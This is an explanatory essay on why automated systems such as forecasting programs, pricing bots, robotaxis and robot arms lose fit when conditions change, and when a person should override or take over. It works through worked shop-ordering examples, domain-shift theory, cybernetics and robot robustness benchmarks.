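# When automated systems stop fitting their task: robots and software under disruption, and the case for human takeover

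## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies use robots and software to forecast sales, order stock, set prices, move goods around warehouses and, in some cities, drive cars. Engineers usually design each system for one job and tune it to do that job well under the conditions they expect. When conditions change, the system may keep running even though its results no longer suit the work, and someone has to decide what to do.

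Yossi Sheffi, who directs the Center for Transportation and Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that a person has to take over when an automated system no longer fits its task. He makes this argument in *The Magic Conveyor Belt*, a 2023 book on supply chains and the future of work, and in *Technology is not enough* (2024), a paper that draws on the book. He says that any robot or program suits a specific set of tasks or a specific domain, but that disruptions, new knowledge, new products, competitors' actions and economic cycles "can render the machine's appropriateness moot, requiring a person to take over the task".

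That sentence is part of a larger argument that technology will change jobs more than it removes them. One of Sheffi's examples is the Chinese retailer JD.com, whose chief executive said in 2018 that he hoped to cut the workforce from 160,000 to under 80,000 within ten years. By 2020 the company employed about 310,000 people. Sales had grown by 70 per cent, and the number of workers per dollar of revenue had risen too. The figures show that heavy automation did not shrink this workforce, but they are not evidence for the narrower claim that people stepped in for machines that had stopped suiting their work.

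### Why automation needs stable processes

Sheffi takes his main reason from Moderna, the COVID-19 vaccine maker. Marcello Damiani, then its chief digital and operational excellence officer, told InnoLead in 2021 that companies slow down their own changes if they automate before their processes are stable, "because automation becomes very rigid". Moderna therefore started with "islands of automation", separate automated parts of the business, and connected them as the processes matured. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2026) similarly reports that automation in drug manufacturing performs best on processes a company already understands well.

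Damiani expected the connected islands to result in full automation. Sheffi disagrees, because that would also require suppliers, customers, competitors and product technologies to stay the same. A factory that makes one product by one process may have that stability for a while. Algorithms can keep operations running in what Sheffi calls a "normal" environment, but elsewhere they need supervision and manual control by skilled operators.

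Moderna's experience doesn't fit this neatly. Damiani said in the same interview that the company produced its COVID-19 vaccine on digital systems it already had. It needed larger quantities, more production lines and a much bigger supply chain, but little that was scientifically new. Moderna had built those systems for many products that share one technology, so a vaccine against a new virus was close to what the designers had planned for. How much a change hurts a system seems to depend on how broadly its designers defined the task, as well as on how turbulent the world is.

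### Five premises

Sheffi's claim has several parts, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

- **P1.** The system's makers fitted it to a bounded task.
- **P2.** The world changes enough to make its outputs worse.
- **P3.** The system neither adapts nor detects the problem in time.
- **P4.** A person would do better on the changed task.
- **P5.** People can take over in time and in sufficient number.

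P1 describes a *narrowly optimised system*, a robot or program that its makers designed or trained to do well on one bounded task under expected conditions. Sheffi gave an example in MIT News' *Yossi Sheffi on AI and the future of the supply chain*. He said autonomous trucks would run from one motorway exit to another and hand over their loads outside cities, because city driving means crossing white lines and doing other things their makers have not programmed them to do. A city street is an *unstructured environment*, a setting whose objects, layout and events nobody arranged or specified in advance for the machine. Most warehouses are still largely structured. Cottrill (2025), in *AI's supporting role in supply chains*, cites MIT research finding that people and robots there mostly work together only on structured tasks.

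P2 is about *fit* (Sheffi's word is "appropriateness"), meaning how well a system's outputs serve the task as it now stands. A common cause of lost fit is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Some shifts don't reduce fit. For example, if customers start paying by phone instead of by card, a forecast of bread sales may be as good as before.

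P3 is the premise most open to challenge from newer technology. Sheffi accepts that systems can improve by learning from the data they collect as they operate, but he claims that large step changes still need people. An industry article from the World Economic Forum (2026) goes further, describing software agents that learn continuously from a company's strategies, decisions and outcomes, so that adaptation becomes part of normal operation. The article is an advocate's forecast and gives no test results. It also leaves decisions that require judgement, relationships and accountability to people, so its disagreement with Sheffi is mostly about how much change a system can handle before someone has to step in.

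P4 is a comparison. A forecast can get much worse in a crisis and still be more accurate than a manager's guess, because the crisis is new to the manager too. People also misjudge when to step in. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* describes research in which employees lost confidence in an algorithm after one small mistake, and other research in which they followed algorithms because disagreeing felt professionally risky. The loss of confidence can turn into *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even where it is better than human judgement.

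As for P5, a capable person can't help much if she arrives late or has too many other machines to look after. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic while waiting for their remote operators, according to the engineer Missy Cummings in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026).

### Four ways for a person to step in

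"Take over" can mean very different amounts of human work. Suppose a grocery shop has a program that forecasts sales from two years of till records and sends the warehouse an order every night.

On Friday the manager hears about a street party and raises the bread order from 40 loaves to 70. The program orders everything else as usual. In an *override* like this, a person changes one output or input of a system that keeps running.

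On another night the program detects a sudden jump in candle sales and sends a planner at head office a query about whether it is a one-off. The planner answers yes, and the program works out the order. The jump is an *exception*, a single situation that a system cannot handle or can handle only with low confidence. The planner's answer is *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance answers a machine's query while the machine keeps doing the task.

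Then a flood closes half the roads in town. The manager ignores the program's orders and decides every quantity herself. This is a *takeover*: a person performs the task in place of the machine. If the whole chain's ordering system is off or unusable, and staff in every shop are phoning suppliers and filling in paper forms, the company has switched to *manual working*, which means that an organisation runs a process by hand.

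The differences matter for safety as well as staffing. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, and remote assistants (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Remote assistance has its own risks. In Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi improperly passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant was asked whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals (Koopman, 2026, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*). Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, considers the remote assistant the trigger.

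Few of Sheffi's examples are takeovers in this strict sense. When the 2008 financial crisis upset demand at Shaw's, a New England supermarket chain, staff adjusted the computer's forecasts, which is overriding. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, General Motors' crisis team did work that no machine had been doing. The shipping company Maersk switched to manual work in 2017 after malware disabled the computers behind its operations at 76 ports and on 800 vessels. That case supports Sheffi's point that recovery depends on people who know how the work is done. But Maersk's software had stopped working altogether rather than become unsuitable for its task, and even a perfectly adaptive program would have failed too.

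Sheffi's book describes more degrees of human involvement than the sentence about taking over does. In the passages that Cottrill summarises, a person may carry out an essential step every time, handle only exceptions, watch a dashboard and act on alerts, or only design a system that then runs alone. If conditions change, a company could move from one of these arrangements to another without anyone doing the whole job by hand.

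### Disruptions, new products and rivals

Sheffi lists several sources of change together, but they damage a system in different ways. A *disruption* is an abrupt event, such as a blackout, a pandemic or a supplier's failure, that changes the conditions a system was built for. The grocery program still has its two years of records, but they now produce bad forecasts. Sheffi traces the problem to the assumption, made in any forecast that relies on history, that the future will have the same structure as the past. Waiting for fresh data only partly solves the problem. Shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but less than a year later sales had fallen below their old level, so a program trained on data from the surge would have ordered far too much.

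A new product, such as an oat drink the shop has just started selling, has no sales records, so the program is missing data rather than relying on outdated data. It can use the sales pattern of a similar product, but how well that works depends on how similar the two are. A person also has no sales records for the drink, though she may have tasted it or seen the advertising.

Competitors are a harder case because they respond to what the system does. If the program cuts the price of milk, the shop across the road may cut its own price the next morning, and the records the program learns from then partly reflect its own behaviour. More data does not solve this problem if the rival keeps adjusting. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs, each following a sensible rule, pushed a biology book on Amazon above $23 million by reacting to each other's prices. There was no outside shock, so a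 system that watched only for unusual events in the wider world could miss the problem.

### Two views of the human role

Sheffi mostly contrasts people with machines in general. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, divides work by how much uncertainty it involves. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) adds a fourth level of behaviour to the three that the researcher Jens Rasmussen described.

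*Skill-based* work, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading, is practised and automatic, with constant feedback to correct errors. Autopilots do this example better than pilots. *Rule-based* work means recognising a situation and applying the right procedure, as when a warning light sends a pilot to the manual. In *knowledge-based* work, no procedure determines what to do, as when the captain of the airliner that lost its engines over New York in 2009 had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River. Cummings adds *expertise*, which comes from using knowledge under widely varying conditions, so a pilot who has handled many failures is more expert than one with the same hours and no failures.

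Cummings would automate skill-based tasks where sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks where people have tested the rules well. For knowledge-based work, she gives machines a supporting role, such as filtering data. Her reason, which is close to Sheffi's, is that optimisation algorithms are "notoriously brittle" because they account only for the measurable variables that designers thought critical. Her scheme suggests that a disruption can turn a rule-based task into a knowledge-based one. In the grocery shop, ordering bread is rule-based in an ordinary week but may be knowledge-based in the first week of a lockdown.

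The order of the levels has probably held up better than the line Cummings drew between human and machine work. In 2014 she cited as a recent breakthrough a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8 per cent accuracy, and machines have since moved a long way up the scale. People also don't always handle uncertainty better than machines. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, iced-up sensors gave false readings, and the pilots, who in her account lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope, crashed the plane. Cummings does not recommend full human takeover. On the flight that landed in the Hudson, the computer helped hold the glide while the captain chose where to come down. In a search task with several robots, an operator who coached the automation got results up to 50 per cent better than the automation alone.

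Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to dividing control between people and computers at all. Engineers have long used a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaces the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that good design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user previews the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus.

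Shneiderman's example of hospital pain relief shows all four combinations of automation and human control. A plain morphine drip has little of either. A machine that picks doses from body sensors has more automation but little human control, and the sensors do not measure the pain a patient feels. A trigger in the patient's hand, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdose, gives control with little automation. Shneiderman prefers a fourth design, in which the patient squeezes the trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

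On this view, the need for a sudden takeover is often a sign of poor design. The grocery program could show the manager its main assumptions, such as the number of customers it expects, and let her change them. If she halved that number during a flood, the program would recalculate every order, so she would be in control without having to do the arithmetic. Shneiderman leaves some tasks entirely to machines, such as firing an airbag, because no person could act fast enough.

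However, he offers a design goal illustrated with successful products, not a measured result. He says that the field lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, and he places combining high automation with high control for complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. He also leaves open how people keep skills they seldom use and stay vigilant when they seldom act. These are the difficulties in P5, and a better screen for the manager does not remove them.

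### What different kinds of evidence can test

P4 is the hardest premise to test because it requires comparing a person and a machine on the same changed task, using an agreed measure of performance. An account of a system's failure does not show that a person would have done better.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a close fit to one task can be lost (P1, P2), and when a system could detect or correct this (P3) | Gives no idea how often it happens |
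| Laboratory tests of robots | How much performance drops when researchers change a scene, object or instruction (P2, P3) | Often no person attempts the same task |
| Simulations and trials of software agents | Responses to shocks, new rules and rivals (P2, P3) | Somebody had to think of the shock in advance |
| Field experiments on overrides | Whether managers' changes improve results (P4) | Conditions may be fairly ordinary |
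| Records from disruptions | How algorithms and people did in a real crisis (P2, P4) | Many things changed at once |
| Robots in service | How often machines need help, and whether it comes (P3, P5) | Much of the data belongs to the operators |
| Case reports | Whether the whole sequence, P1 to P5, ever occurs | Writers pick striking cases |
| Human-factors studies | Whether people notice, respond and perform when asked to take over (P5) | Volunteers in a simulator know they are in a study |

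## Theory: why a system fitted to one task fails when the task changes

Suppose a shop uses a program to decide how many units of a product to order each morning. Each unit costs 4, sells for 10 and is worthless if it doesn't sell that day. Daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so demand is between 80 and 120 units on about two-thirds of days. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. The problem is simple enough that readers can calculate what an outdated order costs and when a person should change it.

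### The cost of an outdated order

An extra unit costs the shop 4 whatever happens and brings in 10 if a customer wants it. The shop should therefore add units until the chance of selling the next one drops to 40 per cent. If D is demand and Q is the order, the best Q satisfies

P(D ≤ Q) = (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6

On a normal curve that point lies 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.253 × 20, or about 105.

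Expected profit is 10 times expected sales minus 4 times the order. Expected sales are a little below mean demand because the shop sometimes runs out:

expected sales = μ − σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = (Q − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. An order of 105 gives expected sales of 94.3 and a profit of 943 − 420, or about 523.

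Now mean demand falls to 60, with the same spread, and the program still orders 105. Expected sales drop to 59.9 and profit to about 179. The best order would be 65, which earns about 283, so the outdated order costs the shop 104 a day. The other 240 of the fall in profit comes from having fewer customers, and ordering differently would not recover it. Accounts of automated systems in a crisis can easily treat these two losses as one.

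Profit can also rise even as the order fits demand less well. If mean demand rises to 140, the old order of 105 earns about 627, more than it ever did before, but the best order, 145, would earn 763. A manager who watched only profit would think the old order was still working well.

### When an override pays

Suppose the manager suspects that demand has fallen and cuts the order to 75. If she is right, the shop earns about 274 instead of 179, a gain of 95. If she is wrong, it earns 440 instead of 523, a loss of 83. Let q be the chance that demand has fallen. The override raises expected profit if 95q exceeds 83(1 − q), so q must be above 83/(83 + 95), or about 47 per cent.

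The general rule is to override when

q > L / (L + G)

where G is the gain from overriding if conditions have changed and L is the loss from overriding if they haven't. Nothing in the rule depends on bell curves or shops. It holds for any choice between leaving a system alone and making one particular change, as long as there are two possible states of the world and the decision-maker cares about average results.

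The threshold depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Order | Profit if mean demand is still 100 | Profit if it has fallen to 60 | Chance of a fall needed to beat 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 523 | 179 | – |
| 95 | 513 | 217 | 21% |
| 75 | 440 | 274 | 47% |
| 65 | 387 | 283 | 57% |

If the manager cuts her order to 95 and is wrong, she loses very little profit, because profit changes slowly near the best order. Cutting to 65 is right only if she is fairly confident that demand will fall. If she puts the chance of a fall at half, her best order is about 88, which a program tuned to either level of demand would not produce.

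The rule shows why it is too generous to judge a manager's instincts by the crises she spotted, as people tend to do. Suppose demand falls on one day in 50, and she has a hunch that it will fall on 90 per cent of those days but also on 5 per cent of ordinary days. In 1,000 days she has 18 correct hunches and 49 false alarms, so when she has a hunch, the chance of a fall is only 27 per cent. Ordering 75 on every hunch would lose about 35 each time on average, while ordering 95 would gain about 3. P4, the premise that a person would do better, therefore depends on how many falls she notices, how many false alarms she has, and how far she changes the order.

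### A bound on error under distribution shift

Computer scientists have a more general result for programs that learn to sort cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) considers a program that learns in a *source* domain and then works in a *target* domain. A domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right answer for each input. In one example, a spam filter learns from existing users' mail and then has to filter a new user's mail, which is different.

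They prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The left side is the error rate of the program h in the target domain, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain. The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, counting only differences that could matter to programs of the same type as h. Engineers can estimate such a divergence without knowing any right answers, by training a second program to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the divergence is small. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single program of the same type as h could achieve. If λ is large, no program of that type does well in both domains, and training on the source domain is poor preparation for the target domain.

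The proof assumes two-way classification, independent samples from two fixed distributions and a class of programs of limited complexity. When engineers estimate d from samples, the bound includes a further term for sampling error. Most importantly, the bound is an upper limit on error, and a program may do much better. The theorem therefore shows when good past performance stops being a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a changed task makes a system fail.

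The shop example shows that λ is the term likely to raise the bound most. Suppose a program uses the date and the weather forecast to answer the question "Will demand exceed 80 tomorrow?", and assume for simplicity that neither is related to demand. When mean demand is 100, the program does best by always answering yes, and it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. When the mean falls to 60, the same answer is wrong 84 per cent of the time. The dates and the weather follow the same pattern as before, so d is zero. Every rule the program could use has error rates that add up to 1 across the two periods, so λ is 1. The bound comes to 1.16, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

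A simpler bound in the same paper is more informative here. It replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new right answers. The chance that "yes" is correct has fallen from 0.84 to 0.16, a difference of 0.68, and adding this to the old error of 0.16 gives exactly the program's new error, 0.84. But calculating that difference requires some records from the new period. An alarm that compared only the program's inputs would never go off, which supports P3, the premise that the system neither adapts nor detects the problem in time.

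Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, calls a change in the inputs *covariate shift* and a change in the rule linking inputs to answers *posterior drift*. For the shop, more rainy days would be covariate shift, and a drop from 90 customers to 50 on a rainy day would be posterior drift. The slides also give a bound on the error that includes a third term, for learning from a limited sample. Only this term shrinks as old records accumulate, so ten years of sales from before a flood are no better than two at predicting the flood's effect.

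### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even a perfect forecast doesn't help a system that lacks a suitable response. Whatever the trouble, the shop's program can only change a quantity. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proved a limit on what such a controller can achieve.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents control as a game on a table. A disturbance selects a row, the regulator responds by selecting a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. His example has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator therefore has to use a different column for each row. Three rows use up all the columns, so the fourth must produce a new outcome. Over all nine rows, the regulator cannot reduce the number of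 different outcomes below three, which is the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

If V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities, the law of requisite variety is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

The term K is buffering, the variety that the surroundings absorb without a response from the regulator. An item that keeps for a month has a large buffer, because the shop can sell today's leftovers tomorrow and a bad order does little harm. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns against a popular version of the law that omits K and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as its environment. A bacterium looking for food lacks that variety, since it can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet it copes with a complicated world.

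The law assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, apart from whatever the buffer absorbs. Under this assumption, it is a theorem about counting, and Ashby stresses that no new device could overturn it. Its practical weakness is that it concerns only the number of responses, not whether they are the ones the job requires. A program that can order any quantity from 0 to 500 has many possible responses, but none of them deals with a closed road.

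A manager can phone another supplier, borrow stock from a neighbouring branch or put a substitute on the shelf. Much of her advantage comes from what the company allows her to do, and a program with a budget and the authority to book vans would have some of the same responses. The example therefore supports P4 less strongly than it seems to. Ashby's law also limits people. He remarks that even a dictator's power to regulate a country amounts to one man-power. A manager who takes over the orders for 500 products has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, which bears on P5's requirement that enough people take over.

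*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a related theorem. Under very broad conditions, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. This close match explains why a narrowly optimised system works well, but a change in the world can spoil the match. A manager's understanding of a business can become outdated in the same way.

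### Robust to expected shocks, fragile to others

Designers usually plan for trouble, but doing so can create weaknesses elsewhere. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, describe this effect in a model of a forest that a forester has divided with firebreaks.

In a simple example, a forester can divide a forest into at most eight patches, and a spark burns down whichever patch it lands in. Nine sparks in ten land in the western half. The best plan is to divide the west into six small patches and the east into two large ones. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 1/12 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 10 per cent of the forest. A forester who ignored the pattern and made eight equal patches would expect to lose 12.5 per cent.

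| Layout | Most sparks in the west, as planned | Most sparks in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Six patches west, two east | 10% burns | 23% burns |
| Four patches in each half | 12.5% burns | 12.5% burns |

If the sparks move east, the optimised forest loses almost twice as much as the plain one, because the fires now start where fire used to be unlikely and the forester had built fewer firebreaks.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, model a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells with a more gradual pattern of sparks. One of their methods adds trees one at a time, each where it most increases the expected harvest. This saves over 90 per cent of the maximum possible harvest, far more than random planting could. But when a forest optimised for a bell-shaped pattern of sparks is exposed to a uniform one, larger fires become more likely than smaller ones. A randomly planted forest is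 not sensitive in this way to where the sparks fall. The optimised forest is also vulnerable to tiny flaws, since a single tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through.

In the model, the designer knows where sparks tend to fall, has limited room for firebreaks and maximises the average harvest. Carlson and Doyle say it is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", though they see the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids and computer networks. The model gives a reason for P1 and P2 to go together, because fitting a design to expected conditions can itself make unexpected ones more harmful.

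A more cautious designer could avoid much of this, according to Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. They gave the forester a strong dislike of large losses, which leads to smaller patches where fires are rare. In their simulation on a 128 by 128 grid, the average harvest fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. They expected the cautious design to cope better with a changed pattern of sparks too, but left that as a conjecture. They also noted that caution could reduce the average yield more in other models.

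The shop can make a similar trade-off. If it always orders 95 instead of 105, it gives up 10 a day in normal times, about 2 per cent of profit, but earns 38 more on a day when mean demand has fallen to 60. This makes a human override less urgent. However, the smaller order protects the shop only when demand falls. If demand rises to 140, the shop earns 58 less than it would have by ordering 105. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that in networks with linear dynamics, a broad class of systems, no design can maximise both robustness and performance.

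### New products as prediction without history

For a new product, suppose the program uses similar products to guess that mean demand will be 100, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 40. Combined with the daily variation of 20, this gives a standard deviation of √(20² + 40²), or about 45. The best order rises to 111, and until sales data arrive, expected profit is about 427 a day, which is 96 less than the 523 for a product with a known mean.

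A new situation is not by itself a reason to think a person's guess is better than the system's. Whether she should choose the order instead depends on the size of her errors. Taking over raises expected profit to 461 if her guesses are typically off by 30, but lowers it to 392 if they are typically off by 50.

Averaging the manager's guess with the program's can beat either one alone. If each has a typical error of 40, and their errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 28 and earns 466. Averaging adds nothing if the manager bases her guess on the same similar product as the program does. It helps if she has information of her own, such as having watched customers try free samples. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of managers setting clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara, cites a range of earlier research in which people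 with private information, working with an algorithm, outperformed the algorithm alone. In these cases it is best for the person and the algorithm to decide jointly, rather than for the person to take over.

### Competitors as feedback

When a rival reacts to a program's prices, each side's output becomes the other's input. Two Amazon booksellers in 2011 are an unusually clear example because the biologist Michael Eisen watched their prices every day and worked out both rules. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how, once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent is an ordinary tactic. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own a copy and needed a margin to cover buying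 one elsewhere if anybody ordered it.

One full round of the two rules multiplies each price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ. Because the product of the multipliers is greater than one, each round adds about 27 per cent and the price grows without limit. The price would have fallen towards zero if the product had been below one, and stayed steady if it had been exactly one. The first price Eisen's lab saw was $1,730,045.91. Two full rounds and one further mark-up bring that to about $3,536,674, within two dollars of the price he recorded at the end of the next day.

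With profnath undercutting by 0.17 per cent, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have started a price spiral. Neither owner could have found the fault by testing one program alone, because each rule works as intended while the other price stays fixed.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed automatically to $134.97. At 27 per cent a round, climbing back to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at a round a day. Sheffi uses the episode to argue that programs don't understand context, since any person can see that a new copy shouldn't cost millions when used ones cost $35. But Eisen points out that the programs had no built-in check on their prices, and an upper limit of a few hundred dollars would have stopped the spiral with no person involved. Automatic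 pricing can also set prices too low. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention thousands of products marked at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

### The Lucas critique

Customers, like rivals, adjust to a program's behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not safely use past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy. People form habits and expectations under the old policy, so their behaviour changes when the policy does. The relationship in the data may then disappear just when the government tries to use it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

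The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it sells about 100 units a day at a price of 10, for a profit of 6 per unit, or 600 a day. On a few Fridays it cut the price to 8 and sold 160 units at a profit of 4 each, or 640. A program that learns from these records will recommend a cut every Friday. Once customers notice the pattern, some will wait for the discount. If 30 of Friday's sales now come from people who would have paid full price earlier in the week, the shop loses 180 in profit on the other days to gain 40 on Friday. The program's recommendation fails because its records, though accurate, came from a period when customers did not expect the discount.

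Lucas's argument applies only when people notice a policy and have reason to adjust to it. It doesn't cover a program that changes a warehouse's delivery route, because customers won't buy bread differently as a result. Lucas proposed building models from things that a policy is less likely to change, such as what people want and can afford, and using them to predict how people would respond. For the shop, this would mean estimating how willing customers are to wait. The critique also applies to a human manager, whose experience comes from customers who were used to the old prices.

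### Systems that keep learning

The obvious objection to P3 is that a modern system can keep adapting. If it learns from each day's sales, the outdated order of 105 is only a temporary problem.

The theory gives the objection a good deal of support. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a program that trains on a mixture of old and new records, with a weight α on the new ones. The gap between the error it minimises and its true error in the new domain is at most

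(1 − α)(½d + λ)

As α, the weight on new data, approaches 1, the difference between the old and new domains stops mattering. But new records are scarce at first, and a program that relies on a handful of them will learn patterns that are there only by chance. The best weight depends on how different the domains are and how much data there is from each.

The shop faces this trade-off every day. A common forecasting method moves the estimate of mean demand a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest day's figure. With a fraction of 10 per cent, the estimate takes about 20 days to come within 5 units of the new mean of 60, and the shop loses about 630 in total. With a fraction of 50 per cent, it takes 3 days and the shop loses about 150. (These totals leave out random variation during the adjustment.) But the faster program also reacts to ordinary good and bad days. When mean demand is stable,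 it loses about 12 a day, compared with 2 for the slower one, so seven weeks of stable demand are enough to cancel out what it saved when demand fell.

A better design can do both, if its makers anticipate the change. Suppose they program in two possible means for demand, 100 and 60, and give the second an initial probability of 2 per cent. After one day with demand of 60, the calculated probability of a fall is 13 per cent. After a second such day it is 53 per cent, which is over the 47 per cent threshold for cutting the order to 75. Sheffi reserves large step changes for people, but in this case a large step is easier to detect than a small one. People do have to give the program the list of steps to look for, but they can do that before anything goes wrong.

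A manager who reads about the road closures the night before still beats this program by two days, which is worth about 190. Her advantage comes from getting the news early, and it would disappear if the program had a reliable feed of road closures.

Learning is also limited by gaps in the data that more computing power doesn't fill. When the shop sells out, its till records the number of units sold, not the number customers wanted. If mean demand rises to 140 while the order stays at 105, the shop sells out on 96 per cent of days and records sales of 105 each time. Learning can even make a program's orders worse when demand is stable. If the program treats sales as demand and re-estimates the mean from them, its order drifts down from 105 and settles at about 93.

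Feedback from rivals is even harder to handle. The two booksellers' programs already responded to fresh data every day, and those responses drove the price up. A program that learns would have to learn how its rival reacts, and those reactions may change because the rival is learning too.

### Systems with very broad training

Broad training challenges P1 instead. If a system has been trained on floods, recessions, price wars and thousands of products, a flood may be a familiar part of its task, and the gap between its training and working conditions is much smaller.

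The yes-or-no question about demand shows what breadth has to provide. Without any information about roads, no single rule could do well both before and after the flood, and λ was 1. If an added input reports whether the roads are open, a rule that answers yes when they are open and no when they are closed works in both periods. It is wrong 16 per cent of the time in each, so λ drops to 0.32. But λ describes the best available rule, which the program still has to learn. If the roads were open on every day in its training data, it cannot learn from that data how closed roads affect sales. A broadly trained system could have learned this from other shops and floods, if they resemble this one.

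Breadth therefore helps most with changes that have happened somewhere before and that leave some trace in the inputs. It also makes P4 harder to defend, because general knowledge of how people behave in a flood is no longer exclusive to the manager. She may still know things that nobody has written down, such as that the baker next door is closing on Friday, but telling the program would be enough, and it could go on placing the orders.

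## Laboratory tests: robots given changed scenes, objects and instructions

Robot arms allow a cleaner test of P2 and P3 than a shop's accounts do, because researchers can change only one thing, such as the camera's position or an object, and run the same task again. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with *vision-language-action models*, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most of these models were trained broadly on pictures, text and the movements of many robots, so the tests also show how well broad training protects a system when conditions change.

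### From a camera image to an arm movement

*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a common two-part design. The first part, a vision-language model trained on images and text, converts the camera picture and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", into numbers that represent the scene and the task. The second part starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps into a plan of 20 small movements, each lasting a twentieth of a second. The arm carries out the first ten, and then the model makes a new plan from a new camera picture.

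Each movement usually consists of seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. Some models pick their movements from a fixed list instead, much as a chatbot picks its next word.

Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations of a task. Training adjusts the model until its movements are close to the demonstrated ones, so it can learn shortcuts. If a soup tin stood in the same place in every demonstration, the model can do well by reaching for that place, whether or not it recognises the tin.

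The standard test is LIBERO, a simulation of one robot arm doing 40 household tasks. Its four sets of ten tasks focus on the positions of objects, the objects themselves, the goals and longer sequences of actions. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran each task from 50 starting arrangements, or 2,000 attempts per model. The simulator counts an attempt as a success if the robot meets the goal within the time limit, which is 11 seconds for the shortest set and 26 for the longest. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, but they have practised these tasks. A high LIBERO score is therefore evidence for P1, a good fit to a bounded task.

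### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models without retraining them. The full test has 10,030 changed tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later ran it on six newer models, including π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence made as the successor to its π0. The table gives success rates in per cent for two models from the first study and π0.5 from the second.

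| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 97 | 97 |
| Camera viewpoint | 14 | 56 | 71 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6 | 32 | 75 |
| Layout of objects | 69 | 74 | 86 |
| Image noise | 79 | 76 | 87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 59 | 80 | 86 |
| Lighting | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Background | 81 | 93 | 96 |

Changing the viewpoint or starting pose reduced performance the most, and changing the lighting or background reduced it the least. A different lamp changes how a bowl looks but not where the arm has to go. When the camera moves, the same spot in the picture matches a different spot on the table, so movements that previously reached the target now miss.

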